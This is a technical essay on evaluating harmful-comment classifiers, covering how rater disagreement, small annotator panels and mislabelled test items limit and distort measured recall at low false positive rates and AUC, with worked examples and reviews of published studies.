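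A developer could thus raise the ceiling at an FPR of 1% from 47% to 78% by hiring five raters per comment instead of one, without changing the classifier. Part of this gain is real if the extra raters are correcting careless mistakes. In the test with a million comments, where one rater in a hundred objects to each ordinary comment, a panel of three raises the ceiling at an FPR of 0.1% from 5.5% to 65%, almost entirely by outvoting such mistakes. But when people sincerely split 60% to 40% over a comment, a larger panel only makes the minority's view less likely to decide the label. The ceiling is therefore partly an artefact of panel size, and recall measured on three-person panels isn't comparable with recall measured on five-person panels.

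Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue that majority votes are usually the wrong reference label. In their simplest example, a classifier labels every item positive, and 60% of people would label each item positive. The classifier agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Its agreement with a panel's majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows, although the people it is meant to serve are no happier with it. They recommend scoring the classifier against each rater separately and averaging the scores.

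Their argument depends on what a label is for. If a comment has no right answer, they define a classifier's value as its average agreement with individual people, which makes individual votes the correct test by definition. They recommend the same approach if there is a right answer but mistakes on obvious cases do more damage than mistakes on borderline ones. But a newspaper must either publish a comment or hide it for everyone, and it could reasonably want to follow the majority of its readers. In that case the population majority is the right target, and a small panel is an imperfect estimate of it.

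Panel size can change which of two imperfect classifiers appears better. Resnick and colleagues constructed an example with three kinds of item, which 96%, 54% and 10% of raters label positive.

| Reference label | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Population majority | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| Majority of 3 | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| One random rater | 61.5% | 61.4% |

The figures are rates of agreement. The first classifier matches the population majority far more often than the second, but matches a panel of three slightly less often. The difference is due to items that split raters 54 to 46. The first classifier matches the majority on these much more often, but a panel of three labels them nearly at random, so this barely raises its agreement with the panel. The reversal is tiny and comes from a case designed to produce it. For anyone comparing classifiers on small panels, the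 more worrying result is that a ten-point lead shrinks to almost nothing.

### The ceiling against a policy ruling

If written rules determine the correct label for every comment, and the classifier can see everything the rules refer to, the highest possible recall is 100% at any false positive rate. A classifier that applied the rules correctly would make no errors, however much the public disagreed with the rules.

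But η may no longer be the best score. Suppose the newspaper's editors apply their rules to the 10,000 comments and judge 420 of them harmful: all 200 in the top group, 150 of the 300 with an η of 0.60, and 70 of the 700 with an η of 0.30. A classifier that ranks comments by how many readers would object can't separate the half of the 0.60 group that breaks the rules from the half that doesn't. Its recall is 70% at an FPR of 1% and 50% at 0.1%. These are the highest recalls a classifier can reach by predicting public opinion, and one that learned the rules could exceed them.

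The DICES conversations are a real case, because the company's safety experts also write the guidelines for its raters. One expert proposed each label and a pool of five others verified it. In the comparison by Aroyo and colleagues, 30% of the conversations were unsafe only according to the experts and 4% only according to the crowd majority. A classifier that copied the crowd majority perfectly would therefore have a recall against the experts of at most 69% (66 out of 96), and only if the experts and the crowd majority had both called all the remaining 66% unsafe. Its FPR would be at least 5.7% (4 out of 70), because the experts called at most 70% of the conversations safe. The classifier couldn't reach both bounds at once. If the experts and the crowd majority had agreed that 20% of the conversations were unsafe, for example, recall would be 40% and the FPR 8%.

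Whether a policy has a recall ceiling of 100% depends on whether its rules are taken to give every post a correct label. Resnick and colleagues note that many platforms assume they do, so that disagreement over whether a post is "dehumanizing" only shows that the post is hard to judge. Others treat the rules as general guidance, under which a post is somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of trained reviewers think so and very dehumanizing if 90% do. On this second view, the formulas for a random rater apply again, with η now standing for the share of trained reviewers who would rule against the post. Detailed rules should push most of these shares towards 0 or 1, but posts with shares in between still limit recall, just as contested comments do.

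### Why agreement between raters is not the ceiling

Researchers often simply treat the agreement between raters as the upper limit for a model. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers that do so. They and a professional search service looked for a source that established the claim and found none.

A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose every comment has a right answer, half the comments are harmful, and two raters are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other. They agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so their agreement is 82%. A perfect model agrees with each rater whenever that rater is right, which is 90% of the time. The model's agreement is higher because only one rater's errors reduce it, while both raters' errors reduce their agreement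 with each other.

The argument doesn't assume that either label is correct. Two random readers agree about the councillor comment 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always gives the majority's label agrees with a random reader 60% of the time.

Boguslav and Cohen also found 20 language-processing systems, described in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between their raters. But the scores may not be comparable, because most of the papers measured the systems by F1, while researchers often measure agreement by kappa, and the two are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero. In one of the papers, the task was to detect lies in real trials, which people do barely better than chance, so the raters' agreement was easy to exceed.

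Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided the mismatch by simulating the raters and using the same measure to compare the model with each rater and the raters with each other. In their first experiment, each item had a single number x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each of two raters labelled the item positive with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Each rater labelled half of 1,000 training items. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to those labels, then compared the model with both raters on 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the average F1 was 0.67 between the model and a rater, and 0.58 between the two raters. Kappa was about 0.35 between the model and a rater, and about 0.16 between the two raters.

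Richie and colleagues made the task harder for the model in their second experiment. They gave the two raters different thresholds, varied how consistent the raters were, let the raters use a second piece of information that the model couldn't see, and added random noise to the model's answers in half the runs. The model still beat the raters' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. These 46 included one that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, in which the raters had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds, and the model lacked a little of their information.

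Giving the raters different thresholds increased the model's lead, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each rater than they were to each other. Seven of the eight losses came from models with noise added to their answers. In the eighth, the raters were very consistent and shared a threshold, and the model lacked important information that both raters used. Harm classifiers face the same risk, for example if raters can see a thread that the classifier can't.

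Evidence also comes from a harm classifier, Jigsaw's first for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Resnick and colleagues reanalysed it using a random sample of 2,000 comments that had at least ten raters each. They estimated that predicting another rater's vote as well as the classifier did would take the combined votes of 4.2 raters, or 7.6 after they recalibrated the classifier's scores, with wide margins of error. If agreement between two raters were the limit, this number could never exceed one. The classifier's original evaluation, which used majorities of ten raters as the reference, had placed its performance between that of three raters and that of five. Resnick and colleagues attribute the gap between the two evaluations to their different reference labels and samples of comments, although the scoring measures also differed.

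Boguslav and Cohen found a correlation of 0.51 between rater agreement and model performance across all the systems they collected. Low agreement is therefore a reason to expect a low score, but it doesn't set a maximum score.

High agreement doesn't guarantee high recall at a low FPR either, as dataset B shows. In the example with 10,000 comments, two random raters agree on 93.7% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.49. A classifier that flags every comment with an η above 0.5 agrees with a random rater on 95.7%, with a kappa of 0.61. One rater, graded against another, has a recall of 53% at an FPR of 3.4%, while a classifier that ranks by η reaches 67% at the same FPR. The classifier beats the human raters on all of these measures, but its recall at an FPR of 0.1% is only 26.5%. A developer who took 93.7% as the ceiling would keep looking for improvements that aren't possible.

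The simulations of Richie and colleagues show the same gap between agreement and low-FPR recall. In their first experiment, where the model clearly outperformed the raters' agreement, the formulas for a random rater give a maximum recall of about 8% at an FPR of 1%. Few items in that experiment have an η close to 1, so even a perfect model could flag only a few items before its FPR reached 1%.

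## Estimating the recall limit from real ratings

In the example with 10,000 comments, every rater fraction η is known exactly. A real dataset contains only votes, often between three and ten per comment, and researchers have to estimate η from them. People sometimes give a different answer when they see the same comment again, which makes raters look more divided than they are. But a few votes can easily be unanimous by chance, which makes raters look less divided.

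### Separating opinions from inconsistency

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, asked how well a classifier could do if individual raters judged its decisions. To count a rater's settled opinion but not a misreading or a passing mood, they defined a rater's primary label as the one they would give most often over many attentive readings, with no memory of earlier answers. If someone would call a comment toxic on eight readings out of ten, their primary label is "toxic" and the other two answers are flips.

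Repeat ratings show how often people flip. Suppose a rater flips with probability p on each reading, independently. Two answers to the same comment differ if exactly one of them is a flip, so the rate of self-disagreement is

r = 2p(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The Jigsaw toxicity data include 100,696 repeat ratings, but very few comments have more than two. Gordon and colleagues therefore sorted the comments into 20 groups by the share of raters who called them toxic, and calculated one flip probability, p, for each group. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of 17.6%.

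Flips make a split look more even than it is. If a share q of raters have the primary label "toxic", the expected share of toxic votes is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten, solving for q gives

q = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

The corrected split is therefore 65 to 35 instead of 60 to 40. Gordon and colleagues present the same example as 54% toxic, 28% non-toxic and 18% votes that are not primary labels. Dropping the 18% gives the same split, apart from rounding.

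If the minority's share of the votes is smaller than p, the formula gives a negative number, and the method replaces it with zero. For example, a single toxic vote out of ten is counted as zero if people flip at least 10% of the time on such comments. Removing these votes helps at a low FPR, where stray votes on ordinary comments can account for most of the missed harm, but it also removes any sincere minority of the same size.

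The formula treats all raters in a group as equally inconsistent. If half the raters never flip and the other half flip 40% of the time, the average flip rate is 20%, but the formula gives 14%.

For datasets without repeat ratings, Gordon and colleagues used singular value decomposition (SVD), a technique that recommender systems use to predict a person's ratings from those of similar people. They counted a vote as a flip if it differed from the SVD's prediction for that rater. On the Jigsaw data, this gives an average flip probability of 16.3%, compared with 12.2% from repeat ratings. The method also counts unusual but sincere opinions as flips, so it tends to remove too much disagreement.

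### A classifier that always sides with the majority

Gordon and colleagues used the corrected fractions to sample up to ten primary labels for each comment. They then scored a hypothetical classifier, which they call an oracle, that always predicts the majority label. The oracle would be perfect in the usual test against majority labels, but it does much worse against individual labels on the Jigsaw comments.

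| Labels used in the test | AUC | Precision | Recall | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw votes | 0.697 | 71.0% | 41.3% | 1.9% |
| Primary labels, flips from repeat ratings | 0.734 | 77.4% | 49.4% | 2.6% |
| Primary labels, flips from SVD | 0.806 | 80.6% | 62.3% | 1.1% |

A recall of 49.4% means that about half of the toxic primary labels were on comments that most raters did not call toxic. This figure depends heavily on how much of the disagreement counts as flips, since the SVD estimate raises recall by 13 points.

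The paper gives the precision with repeat ratings as 0.734 in one passage, but as 0.774 in the table and another passage. The lower number is probably a mistake, because it is identical to the AUC and falls outside the paper's range for precision, 0.773 to 0.781.

The paper doesn't report FPRs, but its other figures imply them. A classifier that only answers yes or no has a single point on the ROC curve, and straight lines join that point to the two corners. The area underneath is (1 + recall − FPR) / 2, so

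FPR = 1 + recall − 2 × AUC = 1 + 0.494 − 2 × 0.734 = 2.6%

This calculation is valid only if Gordon and colleagues computed the AUC from yes-or-no outputs. Their results for a real classifier suggest that they did. The AUC of their LSTM, a type of neural network, fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 against primary labels, where its recall was 49.9% and its precision 51.4%. A yes-or-no classifier with that recall and precision has an AUC of 0.726 if about 9% of the labels are toxic, which is plausible for this dataset. The 0.973 must have come from the full range of scores, because the LSTM's recall against majority labels was 82.7%, and a yes-or-no classifier with that recall can't have an AUC above 0.914. Part of the fall in AUC therefore seems to come from discarding the scores, not from disagreement.

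The implied FPRs are still rough. The majority predictor flags the same comments in all three tests, but the table's three rows imply that it flagged about 6%, 10% and 5% of all comments, and rounding can't explain the difference.

Gordon and colleagues measured accuracy instead of recall on their other four datasets. They collected new ratings for some of these datasets and used existing ratings for others. Raters judged the credibility of news articles, graded web pages for adult content, identified the object in a small photograph (CIFAR-10h), or chose which meaning of a word a sentence uses.

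| Task | Majority predictor against raw votes | Against primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Article credibility | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10h) | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Word senses | 98.7% | 99.7% |

People agree far more about photographs and word meanings than about credibility. The credibility result comes from only 50 articles, though each had 26 raters.

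To check the method, Gordon and colleagues found 2,662 cases in the Jigsaw data in which one person had rated the same comment at least three times. They took each person's most frequent answer as the true primary label, then tried to recover the results from one randomly chosen answer per person. The correction removed only 27% of the error in the majority predictor's accuracy and 36% of the error in its AUC. The estimated flip probabilities were closer, at 11.2% from grouped repeat ratings and 13.6% from SVD, compared with 10.1% in the data.

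Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who wavers might accept either decision, but their method gives credit for only one. They also say that raters may not resemble the people who use a platform, that giving every rater an equal vote disadvantages minorities, and that they have no formal bounds on the method's errors. A developer could inflate the scores by choosing the method's settings badly, so they advise fixing the settings in advance for competitions.

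### Why 0.73 does not limit every classifier

Gordon and colleagues call the majority predictor's results "the highest possible scores that any classifier could ever hope to achieve". Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) repeated the claim for a general audience, giving the real AUC as "at most .73". The claim is correct for accuracy, because predicting the majority label for every comment produces the fewest errors. It is wrong for AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks comments, because the majority predictor gives the same output for a comment that 51% of raters call toxic as for one that 99% do.

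In the example with 10,000 comments, the majority predictor has a recall of 55% at an FPR of 1.4%, so its AUC is 0.77. Ranking the same comments by η gives an AUC of 0.915. Nearly all of the difference comes from comments that most raters call harmless, because the majority predictor gives the same score to a comment with an η of 0.30 and one with an η of 0.01.

The lost ranking matters even more at a low FPR. To reduce the majority predictor's FPR from 1.4% to 0.1%, the newspaper would have to act on a random selection of about 7% of the predictor's flags and ignore the rest. Recall would be 4%, compared with 26.5% for a classifier that ranks by η. The ranking among flagged comments accounts for this difference but adds only 0.002 to the AUC.

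If the estimated fractions are right, 0.734 is a lower limit on the best possible AUC for the Jigsaw comments. The majority predictor flags exactly the comments with η above 0.5, so its true and false positive rates give one point on the best possible ROC curve. That curve never falls below the straight lines joining that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the area under those lines is 0.734.

The same reasoning gives a rough range for recall at a low FPR. The table's precision, recall and implied FPR mean that about 15% of the primary labels were toxic. At an FPR of 0.1%, the best classifier's recall is between 2% and about 36%. The lower bound is the recall from keeping a random selection of the majority predictor's flags. The upper bound holds because every flagged comment has at least as many toxic labels as non-toxic ones, so each false alarm avoided by raising the threshold also removes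 at least one correct flag. At an FPR of 1%, the range is 19% to 41%. The table's inconsistencies also affect these ranges, but the ranges are more useful to an operator than an AUC.

A platform chooses the threshold for flagging a comment. It could flag whatever most people call toxic, but an operator that can tolerate very few false alarms would choose a stricter threshold. Gordon and colleagues could reply that a test should score the platform's decision, because the platform must eventually make a single one about each comment, but that decision depends on the threshold it chose.

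No one appears to have published this objection to the 0.73 figure. The nearest counterpart is a formula for the best possible AUC, for which Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give a full proof:

best AUC = 1 − E[min{η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η)}] / (2π(1 − π))

Here η and η′ are the rater fractions of two randomly drawn comments, and π is the average of η. Suppose one rater votes on each comment. Even the best ranking gets the pair wrong if the comment with the lower η gets a "harmful" vote and the other gets a "harmless" one. The smaller of the two products is the probability of this. The two votes differ with probability 2π(1 − π), so dividing the average of the smaller product by 2π(1 − π) gives the share of pairs with differing votes that the best ranking gets wrong. For the 10,000 comments, the formula gives 0.915, which matches the direct calculation.

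Real classifiers can also score well above 0.73 against individual ratings. The model in *Venire* (2024), a system that helps moderators decide which cases need a panel, predicts how each rater will label a comment. On Kumar and colleagues' data, its AUC was 0.88 against individual ratings and 0.92 against the majority of five. This doesn't directly refute the Jigsaw figure, because the comments are different and an ordinary harm classifier, unlike this model, gives a comment the same score for every rater.

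### Calculating the FPR from rater fractions

Once η is available, the formulas for a random rater give the recall ceiling at any FPR. Jeong and colleagues turn the FPR formula into an estimator for the classifier that flags every comment with an η of at least 0.5. Their first version, which assumes that the true share of harmless labels is known, is correct. Their second version estimates that share by counting the comments with an η below 0.5. This is wrong if individual raters supply the reference labels, because some harmless votes are on comments that most raters call harmful. In that case, the correct estimate of the share is the average of 1 − η.

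In the example with 10,000 comments, dividing by 9,500 comments instead of 9,332 harmless votes only lowers the FPR from 1.39% to 1.37%. But suppose half the comments have an η of 0.6, the rest have an η of 0, and the classifier flags only the first half. The true FPR is 29%, and the second version gives 40%. Jeong and colleagues say that this version converges on the true FPR as the dataset grows, but here it would converge on 40%. Counting comments below 0.5 would be correct if the population majority decided the labels, but the FPR would then be zero.

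### Three votes are not a rater fraction

All these formulas need η, but most datasets give only the share of a few raters who voted "harmful". If η is 0.8, three raters will all vote "harmful" 51% of the time. A researcher who treats the observed share as η will then conclude that everyone considers the comment harmful, even though one person in five doesn't.

Such errors don't cancel out at a low FPR, because the calculation starts with the comments that have the highest vote shares, and these include many contested comments that got unanimous harmful votes by chance. Suppose three people rate each of the 10,000 comments. On average, 255 comments get three harmful votes, although only 171 of these come from the group with an η of 0.95. If the vote shares were exact, the newspaper could flag all 255 without a false alarm, and the ceiling at an FPR of 0.1% would appear to be 41% instead of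 26.5%. But if new raters judged those 255 comments, they would call about 48 of them harmless, for an FPR of 0.5%.

The Jigsaw data may be especially vulnerable to this problem. Jigsaw collected more ratings for comments on which the first raters disagreed, so unanimous comments, which matter most for recall at a low FPR, tend to have the fewest votes.

The same bias affects estimates of the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it by averaging the smaller of η and 1 − η over all items. This requires only the fractions, without a classifier or the texts. In the 10,000-comment example, the average is 4.3%, which is the majority predictor's error rate. But estimating η from a few votes per item biases the result downward, because the less common vote's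 share of a small sample is often too low.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that the bias, on average, makes the task look easier than it is. For items on which raters mostly agree, the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of votes, so doubling the votes roughly halves it. For evenly split items, it shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many.

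*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) measured the bias in simulated data with seven emotion categories, where the lowest possible error rate was 26.1%. Raw vote shares understated that rate by 7.2 percentage points with three raters and 4.4 points with five.

### Testing on different raters

The bias arises because the same votes are used both to choose which comments to flag and to evaluate that choice. Ishida and colleagues show that it disappears if a separate source identifies which side the majority is on. The votes are then used only to estimate what share of people disagree with the majority, and even a small sample gives an estimate that is correct on average.

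A researcher without that information can split the raters. Inoshita divides each item's raters into two groups, using one to estimate the limit and the other to test it. For low-FPR recall, one group's votes would rank the comments and a rater from the other group would supply the reference label. This normally underestimates the ceiling, because a ranking based on a few votes is worse than a ranking based on η. Treating vote shares as exact overestimates it, so together the two methods give a range. For the 10,000 comments, the expected results are:

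| Votes used to rank each comment | FPR | Same votes treated as exact | Tested on one new rater | True ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 66% | 38% | 47% |
| 10 | 1% | 53% | 44% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 41% | 6% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 29% | 20% | 26.5% |

With three votes per comment, the range at an FPR of 0.1% is so wide that it is almost useless. Ten votes narrow it considerably. If the raters saw the whole thread, the lower figure could still be too high for a classifier that sees only the comment, because their votes would contain information that the classifier lacks.

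*Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) similarly calculates bounds on the best possible AUC when each item's probability is known only as an interval. In a simulation where the best possible AUC was 0.764, the bounds always contained it, but the method is meant to show how uncertain the ranking is, not to give a tight estimate.

A classifier's scores can also replace the first group of raters. Ushio and colleagues (2025) use isotonic regression, which converts scores into probabilities by fitting a curve that never falls as the score rises. This method needs only one vote per item, and its estimate of the Bayes error approaches the true value as the dataset grows, if the scores rank the items correctly.

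That condition is hard to meet. If half of all comments are certainly harmful and the rest are certainly harmless, a classifier that gives every comment a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores imply a Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero. More generally, a classifier that ranks comments badly makes the estimated recall limit too low, and calibrating its scores doesn't improve the ranking. Jeong and colleagues suggest estimating η by averaging the votes on similar items, but comments with nearly the same wording can have opposite meanings.

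Even with many votes per item, the estimated limit will be wrong if the raters had a different task from the people who supplied the reference labels. In CIFAR-10h, about 50 people labelled each photograph shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels came from searches for full-size images. Ushio and colleagues show that the Bayes error estimated from these votes is higher than the 0.05% error rate a real model achieved on the original labels. A harm dataset would have the same problem if its extra raters saw less of the conversation than the original raters did.

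### Fitting a model to the votes

Another remedy is to estimate the distribution of η over the whole dataset instead of estimating η for each comment. If a quarter of comments with three harmful votes would get a harmless vote from a fourth rater, a model can account for that without identifying those comments.

Inoshita fitted such a model, which estimates common patterns of agreement from all the items and uses them to adjust each item's vote shares. In the simulation, it reduced the bias from 7.2 points to 0.1 with three raters, and from 4.4 points to 0.3 with five. But the simulated data came from the same family of distributions that the model assumes, so the adjustment would probably work less well on real data.

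MD-Agreement contains 10,753 texts that five people each rated as offensive or not. Inoshita's estimates of the lowest possible error rate on this dataset range from 17.3% to 21.2%, or 13.7% after removing what the method treats as rater noise. A publicly available classifier not trained on the dataset had an error rate of 33.2%, so between 41% and 64% of its errors were unavoidable, depending on the estimate. Inoshita warns that with so few votes per text, the effect of removing noise is hard to separate from small-sample bias. Gordon and colleagues' correction is open to the same problem, because it pushes vote shares that are already too close to 0 or 1 even closer.

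*When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) shows how a fitted model can produce a recall ceiling. The paper studies software that checks videos of gallbladder surgery to confirm that the surgeon has the clear view of certain structures needed before clipping a duct or artery. Three experts from a pool of 20 judged each video, and the majority decided the label. The researchers fitted a beta-binomial model, which assumes that the share of experts who would approve a video follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A perfect recognizer would know that share for every video, so the model gives the highest recall possible at any limit on false confirmations.

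Disputed videos are inadequate ones that one of the three experts had approved. Xiang and colleagues prove that, among recognizers with the same overall rate of false confirmations, the perfect one wrongly confirms the largest number of these videos. Their actual system also made more of its mistakes on disputed videos. With its limit on false confirmations set to 10%, it wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 in the test (21%), and it confirmed only 35% of the adequate videos in time.

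The ceiling depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and three votes per item can't test that assumption very well. Two invented datasets of 1,000 comments show how badly it can fail:

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and their rater fractions | 500 at 0.8, 500 at 0.2 | 180 at 1, 640 at 0.5, 180 at 0 |
| Expected comments with 3, 2, 1 and 0 harmful votes out of 3 | 260, 240, 240, 260 | 260, 240, 240, 260 |
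| Recall ceiling at an FPR of 0.1% | 0.4% | 36% |

With three votes per comment, the two datasets have identical expected vote counts, so no statistical method could tell them apart, however many comments there were. But the recall limit is 90 times higher in one of them, because it contains comments that everyone calls harmful. A fourth vote per comment would start to separate the datasets, since all four raters would vote "harmful" on about 206 comments in the first and 220 in the second.

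Collecting many votes on a few comments often takes fewer votes than collecting a few more on every comment. The newspaper could get 40 votes on each of the 500 comments that its classifier scores highest and one vote on each of the other 9,500. That takes 29,500 votes, slightly fewer than three votes on every comment. For a comment with an η of 0.95, 40 votes would estimate η with a standard error of about 0.03, and the single votes are enough to estimate the total number of harmful and harmless labels. But if the classifier gives low scores to some comments that nearly everyone calls harmful, the newspaper won't discover that it could have flagged them with few false positives, and its estimate of the ceiling will be too low.

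## How wrong test labels distort the measured ROC curve

Even when the recall ceiling under written rules is 100%, the highest recall a test can show may be much lower, because labellers may have misread some test comments or misapplied the rules.

### A perfect classifier on imperfect labels

Suppose the newspaper builds a test set of 1,000 comments labelled harmful and 10,000 labelled harmless. Of the comments labelled harmful, 100 are actually harmless, and of those labelled harmless, 200 are actually harmful. Let α be the share of items labelled harmful that are actually harmless, here 10%, and β the share of items labelled harmless that are actually harmful, here 2%.

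A perfect classifier scores all 1,100 harmful comments above every harmless one. As the newspaper lowers the threshold, the classifier flags all the harmful comments before any harmless ones, but the test counts 200 of these harmful comments as false alarms. A measured FPR of 1% allows 100 false alarms, and the classifier reaches that limit after flagging about half of the harmful comments. By then it has flagged 450 of the 1,000 comments labelled harmful, so its measured recall is 45%. A measured FPR of 0.1% allows only ten false alarms, and measured recall is 4.5%.

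The same reasoning works for any classifier. An item labelled harmful really is harmful with probability 1 − α, and the classifier then flags it at its true TPR. With probability α the item is harmless, and the classifier flags it at its true FPR. Items labelled harmless work the same way, so:

measured TPR = (1 − α) × TPR + α × FPR

measured FPR = (1 − β) × FPR + β × TPR

These equations assume that label errors are independent of the classifier's scores. For example, truly harmful items that are mislabelled must score as high on average as those labelled correctly.

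Until a perfect classifier has flagged all the harm, its true FPR is zero. Its measured recall at a measured FPR of t is therefore:

(1 − α) × t / β, for any t below β

No classifier can exceed this limit if the errors are independent of its scores and α + β is below 1. The formula also gives a check on the labels. If a classifier has a measured recall of r at a measured FPR of t, then β is at most t / r. For example, a measured recall of 50% at a measured FPR of 0.1% means that at most 0.2% of the items labelled harmless are harmful.

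If the newspaper uses the test to choose a threshold, the wrong labels could also lead it to set the threshold too high. At a measured FPR of 1%, the perfect classifier's true FPR is zero and its true recall is 50%. The newspaper could lower the threshold and catch the other half of the harm without adding any false alarms, but the measured FPR would double to 2%.

Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, show the same effect for an imperfect classifier. They limit missed cases of something serious, such as a disease, but the same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful comments are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that 15% of the comments labeled harmless are actually harmful (β = 15%). A threshold of 2.52 then gives a measured FPR of 5%, but the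 true FPR is only 0.6% and true recall is 30%. With correct labels, the threshold for a 5% FPR would be 1.64, and recall would be 64%.

Physicists have the same problem when they test detectors that tell neutrons from gamma rays, because they can't get a pure sample of either. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) labelled particles from a californium source by their flight time. Gamma rays travel faster than neutrons, so they labelled particles that arrived within 5 nanoseconds as gamma rays and those that took 45 to 55 nanoseconds as neutrons. A few neutrons from earlier or background events still arrived in the gamma-ray window, and some gamma rays arrived in the neutron window.

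The researchers estimated that 1.0% of the particles labelled gamma rays were neutrons and 6.4% of those labelled neutrons were gamma rays. They used these estimates to reverse the two equations and found that the classifier was much more accurate than it appeared on the measured ROC curve, because many of its apparent mistakes were correct answers on mislabelled particles. If neutrons stand for harmful comments, a perfect classifier would have a measured recall of about 94% at a measured FPR of 1%, but only 9% at 0.1%. Nobody knows the true error shares for these particles, so the researchers could only check that their estimates made physical sense.

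### Why the AUC barely changes

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give the corresponding formula for the AUC:

measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × AUC + (α + β) / 2

The measured AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen comment labelled harmful scores higher than a randomly chosen comment labelled harmless. If both labels are right, this probability is the true AUC. If one label is wrong, the two comments belong to the same class, so either is equally likely to score higher. If both are wrong, the probability is 1 minus the true AUC. In the newspaper's test, both labels are right for 88.2% of pairs, one is wrong for 11.6% and both are wrong for 0.2%. A perfect classifier's measured AUC is therefore 0.882 + 0.116/2 = 0.94, even though its measured recall on the same test is 4.5% at an FPR of 0.1%.

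The measured AUC rises linearly with the true AUC, so apart from sampling error, label errors don't change which of two classifiers has the higher AUC. Xie, Liu and colleagues use this in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) to prove that the model with the best AUC on contaminated labels also has the best true AUC. Menon and colleagues present evidence that essentially only the AUC and the balanced error (the average of the miss rate and the FPR) have this kind of immunity to label errors.

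Comparisons of low-FPR recall have no such protection. Consider two more invented classifiers on the newspaper's test:

- Classifier C scores 60% of the harm above every harmless comment, and can't tell the other 40% from harmless comments.
- Classifier D scores 30% of the harm above every harmless comment. Next come 0.5% of the harmless comments, then another 65% of the harm. It can't tell the last 5% of the harm from the remaining harmless comments.

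| Classifier | True recall at 1% FPR | Measured recall at 1% FPR | True AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 45% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| C | 60% | 45% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| D | 95% | 27% | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Classifier C ties with the perfect classifier because mislabelled comments use up the whole false positive allowance while both are still flagging the first half of the harm. How they rank comments below that threshold doesn't affect the result. Classifier D is far better than C at a true FPR of 1%, but the mislabelled comments and its own few mistakes use up the allowance before it reaches most of the harm. A developer choosing by measured recall would pick C over D. The AUC puts all three classifiers in the correct order here, although it can hide large differences at a low FPR when the labels are right.

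### The same raters on different test sets

α and β describe a test set, and they can change even when the raters don't. Suppose raters catch 80% of harmful comments and wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones. If half of 10,000 comments are harmful, the raters miss 1,000 harmful comments and wrongly mark 50 harmless ones. The 5,950 comments labelled harmless then include 1,000 harmful ones, so β is 17%. If only 1% of the comments are harmful, the raters miss 20 and wrongly mark 99. Now β is just 0.2%, but more than half of the comments labelled harmful are harmless.

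Menon and colleagues give the general conversion. If π is the true share of harmful items and m is the share that raters label harmful, then:

α = (1 − π) × (share of harmless items wrongly marked) / m

β = π × (share of harmful items missed) / (1 − m)

The table shows the results for a perfect classifier and the same raters.

| Share of comments that are harmful | α | β | Measured recall at 1% FPR | Measured recall at 0.1% FPR | Measured AUC |
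|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 16.8% | 6% | 0.6% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 2.2% | 41% | 4.1% | 0.94 |
| 5% | 19.2% | 1.1% | 77% | 7.7% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 55.3% | 0.2% | 45% | 22% | 0.72 |

With correct labels, recall at a given FPR doesn't depend on how common harm is. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows in simulations that it does depend on this when the reference labels contain errors. In the table, measured recall at an FPR of 1% is highest when β is close to 1%. When harm is more common than at that point, flags on harmful comments that raters missed count as false positives and use up the 1% limit. When harm is rarer, the classifier can flag all of it within the limit, but many of the comments labelled harmful are actually harmless. The classifier correctly doesn't flag these, which lowers measured recall.

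Developers often add harmful items to a test set because a random sample would contain too few to measure recall. This makes the recall estimate less noisy, but it also raises β, the error that matters most at a low FPR. A developer could measure a classifier's recall as 6% on a half-harmful benchmark and 45% on a sample of ordinary traffic, and mistakenly look for the cause in the classifier.

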